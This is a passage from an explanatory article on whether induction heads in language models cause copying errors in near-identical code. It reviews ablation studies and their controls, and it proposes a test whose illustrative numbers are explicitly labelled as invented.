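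The model with less copying still learned abstract tasks, such as naming capitals, in which the answer is not in the text it has to continue. It averaged 19.5% across 34 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Part of the ordinary model's score came from copying, because in some tasks the right answer also appeared in one of the examples. When the researchers excluded such examples, the model with less copying averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model averaged 15.1%.

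Function-vector heads also formed in the new model and remained important for these tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* had found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and suggested that induction makes them easier to learn. The new results show that function-vector heads can form without a sudden rise of strong induction heads. Weaker prefix matching could still help them form, since the training did not eliminate it.

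Şahin and colleagues did not test near-identical code, but they have released their models, so others could. If induction heads cause the error, then given `total_price` and the start of `total_weight`, the model that copies less should favour `price` over `weight` less strongly than the ordinary model does. Comparing the logits at that point would be fairer than comparing whole functions, because the model that copies less may also be worse at writing the shared tokens.

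### Less copying is not enough

A model that copies less does not automatically find the right answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this with prompts that define endings for made-up words:

```text
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug = ?
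```

The right answer is `wug-or-nak`. A model that reuses the second ending of the closest example, `zud-or-um`, writes `wug-or-um` instead. As with `p1` in the second iterator, the only mistake is a part that should have changed but didn't.

Of the 17 models tested, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the right one, and three were in between. Size does not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

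The researchers also tested OLMo-2-7B at several stages of its training. At each stage they blocked the model's attention to either the `um` in the closest example or "many" in the question, and measured how much its preference between the two answers changed. At first, blocking `um` had the larger effect. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, this reversed, and blocking "many" had the larger effect. The model did not choose the right form from four options more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it needed about 3.6 trillion to write the right form without options. So for a long stretch of training, the model depended more on the question than on the closest example but still usually failed.

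Suppressing the copy did not produce the right answer either. In a model with 360 million parameters, Yang and colleagues added a training penalty that almost stopped ten heads from attending to the conflicting ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Training on documents that define endings and then use them did work, both in this model and in a larger one. The researchers selected the ten heads because they favoured the copied answer and did not test them for prefix matching, so the heads may not be induction heads. Still, anyone who disables heads to remove the `price` error should check whether `weight` or some third token replaces it.

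### Does "induction" now explain everything?

A sceptic could object that "induction" is now too broad to be useful. If a model writes `price`, a token induction head copied it. If it writes `unitPrice`, a concept induction head carried the meaning, and if it writes a number that occurs nowhere in the prompt, a function induction head passed on a rule. Because the explanation fits every outcome, it can't predict which one will occur. The heads also aren't a single group. In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found no overlap even between function induction heads and function-vector heads, although both pass on something like a task.

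The best reply is that each kind of head makes its own prediction, which a change to the prompt can test:

| Kind of head | Error it could cause | Change to the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction | `price` in `total_weight` | Remove the match before `price` | Error becomes rarer |
| Concept induction | `unitPrice` copied from `unit_price` | Replace the name with random letters | Copying across spellings becomes rarer |
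| Function vector | Ordinary sum in `total_discount` | Make the earlier functions follow no common pattern | Error becomes rarer |
| Function induction | 12 for `f(11)` | Change the earlier results to x + 3 | Wrong answer becomes 14 |

This reply works only if researchers specify the kind of head before they see the error. Ye and colleagues did something close to this when they identified six heads on one task, then disabled the same heads on others. Gao and colleagues went further and used a circuit to predict new errors. Their model closes a list with `]` or `]]` depending on the average of a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average, and the model did wrongly write `]`. An unmatched bracket in a comment made it write `]]` after a simple list. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

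Nobody has yet made such a prediction for concept induction, function-vector or function induction heads on near-identical functions. Even if the predictions in the table were correct, they would not cover the altered binary search, because its prompt contains no earlier results from which a head could infer what the usual version returns. They would not cover arithmetic errors either.

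## Testing the explanation by disabling heads

If induction heads make a model write `price` in `total_weight`, disabling them should make the error less likely. But a lower error rate alone would be weak evidence, because badly damaging a model can flatten all its logits, which makes any one kind of error less likely. If the logit of `price` leads that of `weight` by 2, such damage could shrink the lead to 0.2, whichever heads the experimenter disabled.

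Before blaming induction heads, an experimenter has to show that disabling them shrinks the lead, that the model still predicts other code about as well as before, and that disabling the same number of comparable heads shrinks the lead much less. Comparable heads should at least be in the same layers, since many later components depend on the early ones. Ye and colleagues' ablation of function induction heads is a good example, because it removed the "add one" rule completely but left ordinary addition intact.

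Checking a model's other abilities can change the conclusion. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who ran the test with redefined words) deleted two dimensions of the running representation in several models. In Pythia-6.9B, this removed 89.5% of the benefit of seeing a random sequence a second time, while deleting two random dimensions removed only 0.2%. However, the targeted deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, meaning the model typically gave the actual next token about 5,000 times less probability. A model this damaged would stop writing `price` and nearly everything else, so the loss of `price` would not show that induction heads had produced it.

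The method used to disable a head also affects the result. Setting the head's output to zero removes even what it adds to every text, which later layers may rely on, whereas replacing the output with an average keeps that part. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) compared the two methods on small models that copy a final number from their written working. In a Gemma model, zeroing a single head lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points. When outputs were replaced with averages, the heads mattered as a group.

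### Pattern tasks

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports the best-known ablations of this kind on larger models. In one task, the prompt labels sequences such as `X H X H` as "Foo" and sequences without a pattern, such as `Z E W F`, as "Bar", and the model has to label a new sequence. In another, the labels depend on the kinds of words in a pair, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

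The researchers disabled the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten in Llama-3-8B, by replacing their outputs with averages. As a control, they disabled random heads from the same layers. They also ran a narrower test, in which the induction heads stayed on but could not attend to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same kind. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give about 50%:

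| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads disabled | Only their induction links blocked | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 |

On repeated letters, blocking the links lowered Llama's accuracy by 26.0 points, most of the 31.6-point drop from turning the heads off completely. This indicates that the heads contribute mainly through what they retrieve from those places, which the ablation alone doesn't show. The effect on word pairs was small partly because the task was easy with ten examples. When Crosbie and Shutova disabled 3% of the heads, Llama's accuracy on word pairs fell to 69.4%, compared with 98.3% when they disabled random heads instead.

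They found similar effects on ordinary language tasks, where they measured how much ten examples improve a model's accuracy. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, disabling 1% of Llama's heads removed 63.8% of the improvement if those were induction heads, compared with 11.8% if they were chosen at random.

These results have two limitations. First, the selected heads may include some function-vector heads, which mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in later comparisons. Blocking attention to the labels could also have affected those heads. Second, the induction heads help the model find the right answer in all these tasks, so an experiment on code errors would still have to show that they sometimes cause wrong answers.

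### The preference for the next word

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model tends to repeat an earlier continuation when no answer is right. They gave the model 500 common words in random order, repeated one from the middle of the list, and measured how likely the model was to continue with the word that had followed it the first time.

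The base version of Gemma-2-9B gave that word a probability of 7.1% on average. With the 30 strongest induction heads disabled, the probability fell to 0.2%, which is what each word would get if the model chose from the list at random. Disabling 30 random heads instead lowered it to 2.2%, so part of the fall may have been due to general damage to the model.

In most of the other models, disabling random heads strengthened the preference. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.10% to 0.93% with 100 random heads disabled. Olsson and colleagues reported a similar result in small models, where disabling most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Some heads evidently suppress copying, which complicates the use of random heads as a control. If disabling them makes `price` more likely, comparing them with induction heads will overstate the effect of disabling the induction heads.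 Each condition must therefore also be compared with the intact model.

Bajaj and colleagues also had two instruction-tuned models repeat lists of 14 letters in order, and measured how often a model followed each recalled letter with the correct next one:

| Heads disabled | Llama, induction | Llama, random | Qwen, induction | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
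| 50 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

With 50 heads disabled, the difference between ablating induction heads and ablating random heads is very clear. With 100 disabled, random ablation does about as much harm, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of induction heads. Someone who saw only the last row could wrongly conclude that induction heads matter no more than other heads.

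### Induction activity and dependence on it

A model can show a lot of induction activity without depending on it much. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text alone and others on ordinary text plus snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. For the remaining models, they added snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

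The snippets increased the activity of induction heads, but the models did not become consistently better at learning from examples. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on ordinary text. On a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text did best. Some of the benchmarks are very hard for models of this size, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

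Disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than disabling random heads, and the largest relative drop was in the models trained on ordinary text. These models had weaker induction activity but depended more on the few heads responsible for it. Strong attention to the earlier `price` is therefore not enough to show that induction heads caused the `price` error, even in a model with many active induction heads.

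Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They identified the training samples that contributed most to the formation of induction heads in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files. Removing up to 10% of the samples delayed the heads, duplicating them made the heads form sooner, and in-context learning changed in the same direction. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. However, repetitive files could also train other copying components, so changing the data is less specific than disabling a head.

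The results for *Copy-Paste Language Models*, published in October 2026, are a warning against using the number of induction heads as a measure of copying. These models have a second output component that points to a place in the context and proposes the token found there. The final prediction mixes this proposal with the ordinary one:

p(token) = (1 − λ) p_ordinary(token) + λ p_copy(token)

The model recomputes λ, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. By the usual test on random tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter versions contain 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Yet the versions that can attend to the whole context repeat random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models get worse as the distance grows. The new component apparently does copying that ordinary models spread across many heads.

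Disabling the four remaining heads might therefore leave a copying error in place. But part of the question would be easy to test in these models. At the point of difference in `total_weight`, an experimenter could measure how much of the probability of `price` comes from λ p_copy, then set λ to zero and see whether `weight` becomes the most likely token.

### Heads that cover for each other

Ordinary models have no such switch, and their induction heads can replace one another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a two-layer model without MLPs. The model received two images with arbitrary labels and had to label a third image from one of the two classes. All eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree.

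Disabling the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only 1%, and disabling any other had almost no visible effect. But when the researchers kept only the strongest head in that layer and disabled the other seven, the model still got about 98% right. The seven weaker heads together did equally well without the strongest. Because disabling one head at a time could wrongly suggest that no single head matters, Singh and colleagues advise against relying only on experiments that remove heads.

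GPT-2 Small shows the same problem on a larger scale. In Wang's experiments, its five best-known induction heads account for 60.8% of the benefit from repeated random text. Wang had also used connections in the weights to identify a group of 30 heads that includes these five. Disabling the whole group removed 94.7% of the benefit, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Most of the other 25 heads had very little effect when disabled individually. But the group makes up about a fifth of the model's heads and includes two known for copying names, so disabling it tests more than induction.

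Models also differ in how many heads an experimenter has to disable to see an effect. In *The Readout Shortcut*, a Qwen model's accuracy dropped sharply only when around 14 or 15 heads were disabled. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B still copied a Python loop exactly with 32 token induction heads disabled, while Llama-2-7B rewrote the same loop.

Disabling induction heads can make a model repeat itself more. In a small experiment on GPT-2, turning off the six strongest induction heads raised a measure of repetition over short stretches of text by 0.31, while turning off other heads changed it by −0.02. After "The capital of India is", for example, the ablated model's first choice was "India". The effect was largest with about four heads off and then declined. The reason for the increase in repetition is unclear, though other copying heads may gain influence when induction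 heads are disabled. A researcher who only counted how many words of an old function reappear in a new one could conclude that the ablation had increased copying. Measuring how far one particular wrong token leads the correct one avoids this problem.

### The closest experiments so far

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that disables induction heads on near-identical functions. *Copying Before Suppression* is the nearest precedent for showing that copying heads cause a wrong answer. It uses sentences with one repeated name. In one, Mary and John went to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", but Pythia models go through a stage during training when they prefer "John".

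The researchers selected the heads that seemed to cause this preference on one set of prompts, then tested them on prompts with different names and wording. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name is repeated. An average over many names favours none of them, so an improvement can't come from inserting a competing name. In all four models, the replacement raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's, by 0.18 to 0.80. The largest gain was in the official 160-million-parameter model, where the wrong name had led by about 0.75 on average in the main tests.

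To check that the heads copy, the researchers swapped only what the heads read at the first "John" for what they would read at another name. The heads' contribution shifted to the new name. An experiment on `price` should make the same kind of swap, but the heads here are probably not acting as induction heads. The sentence ends in "to", and the only earlier "to" comes before "the", so literal prefix matching would favour "the" over "John".

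The nearest work on code is *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 45 short Python snippets whose names or comments match what the code does, then made two variants of each. One variant changes the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and the other changes the code, for example from `0` to `1`. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the output. Their accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average when description and code disagreed, and many wrong answers fitted the description. The researchers included only variants that caused a conflict for at least one of the models, so the drop would be smaller for a random selection of functions.

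Abdelsalam and colleagues also used activation patching on the whole running representation, one token and layer at a time. A score of 1 means that the patch fully shifts the model's preference from one output to the other. The median was 1.01 at the changed token, with the peak around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, with the peak near the end of the model. The method nearly guarantees both values, because replacing a token's representation in an early layer is much like editing the token, and by the last layers the final position already contains the prediction.

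The median of 0.52 at a few tokens in between, around layers 10 and 11, is more interesting. In a check for whether a number is odd or even, one of these tokens was the `0` that the remainder is compared with. But patching everything at a token doesn't show which heads moved the information there, and Abdelsalam and colleagues leave disabling individual components to later work. Their prompts also contain only one version of each function, so there is no earlier version to copy.

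### A proposed test

The following experiment is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It would use pairs of functions like `total_price` and `total_weight`, whose bodies differ in one token. The new function's name or a comment has to make clear which token is right. The experimenter gives the model the correct text up to the point of difference and measures

g = logit of the old token − logit of the new token

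A positive g means that the model gives the old token, here `price`, a higher probability than the new one. Each new function appears in three prompts: after the earlier version, after unrelated code of the same length, and with no code before it. The unrelated code controls for length, since a longer prompt can lower accuracy by itself. Using every pair in both directions, so that `weight` is sometimes the old token, would cancel out any general bias toward one of the words.

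The experimenter then repeats the measurements after each of three changes to the model. The first disables the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random tokens. The second disables control heads from the same layers that matter about as much for ordinary code. In both cases, the disabled heads should output their average over unrelated code. The third change leaves all heads on but stops the prefix-matching heads, at the point of difference, from attending to the earlier `price`.

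The number of disabled heads should increase in steps, and the results stop being useful once the model predicts ordinary code much worse. The code used to check this must not contain repeated passages. On near-identical functions, induction heads help predict all the tokens that stay the same, so disabling them should worsen predictions there even if it affects nothing but induction.

Testing two of the four possible causes requires a different task. In the test for failed matching, the prompt contains both versions, and the model has to reproduce the new one word for word. In the test for failed computation, the model has to state what the new function returns, and its answer may be wrong without matching the other version's output.

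| Cause of the error | Earlier version removed | Induction heads disabled | Only the link to the old token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by induction heads | g becomes negative | g becomes negative | g falls, perhaps by less |
| Memory from training | g stays positive | g hardly changes, or rises if the heads help the model use the prompt | g hardly changes |
| Failed matching | g becomes negative | Both logits fall, so g moves towards 0 | g becomes negative, because the right place is still available |
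| Failed computation | Answer stays wrong | Answer stays wrong, or errors increase if the heads fetch values | Answer stays wrong |

Disabling the control heads should make little difference in any row. For the first row, the measurements might look like this:

| Prompt | Intact | Induction heads disabled | Control heads disabled | Link blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, g | 2.0 | −0.7 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
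| Unrelated code, g | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Difference | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The difference between the two prompts measures the effect of having the earlier version in the context. Disabling the induction heads reduces this difference from 3.5 to 0.6, so they account for about 83% of the effect (1 − 0.6/3.5). The control heads account for 6%, and the single link for 63%. When only the two tokens are considered, disabling the induction heads lowers the probability of `price` from 88% to 33%.

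General damage would produce a different pattern. If it halved all the logits, g would be 1.0 after the earlier version and −0.75 after unrelated code. The difference would fall by half, but the model would still prefer `price`.

Blocking the link might not change g even if the error comes from copying, because information about `price` can reach the point of difference through tokens in between. Kukreja and colleagues found that blocking attention to an irrelevant sentence had much less effect than replacing the heads' outputs. When they stopped heads in the middle layers from attending to the sentence from the last position, the right answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. Replacing the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the sentence reversed 41 to 90% of the drop the sentence had caused in that logit. The replacement was not selective, because it also removed 45 to 87% of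 the benefit from a sentence that stated the answer.

If disabling the induction heads has no effect either, other heads may be compensating for them. The experimenter could then patch the induction heads' outputs from the run with the earlier version into the run with unrelated code. The two prompts have equal length, so the positions line up. If g rises well above its usual value of −1.5, the induction heads can promote the old token, even though the model doesn't need them to. If g stays the same, and disabling more of these heads also makes no difference, they are probably not the cause. If g falls only when the experimenter disables heads with low prefix-matching scores, that would point to general copying, which the experimenter could confirm using a prompt without the matching cue.

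Running the test only on pairs with an unusually large g would be a mistake, because almost any disturbance tends to make an extreme value less extreme, so even random ablations would seem to reduce the error. The results should cover all pairs, with those that the intact model gets wrong reported separately. The test also requires access to a model's internal values. *IndustryCode* attributes Doubao-1.6's stray `K` to induction heads, but the model is proprietary, so only its developer could check that diagnosis this way.
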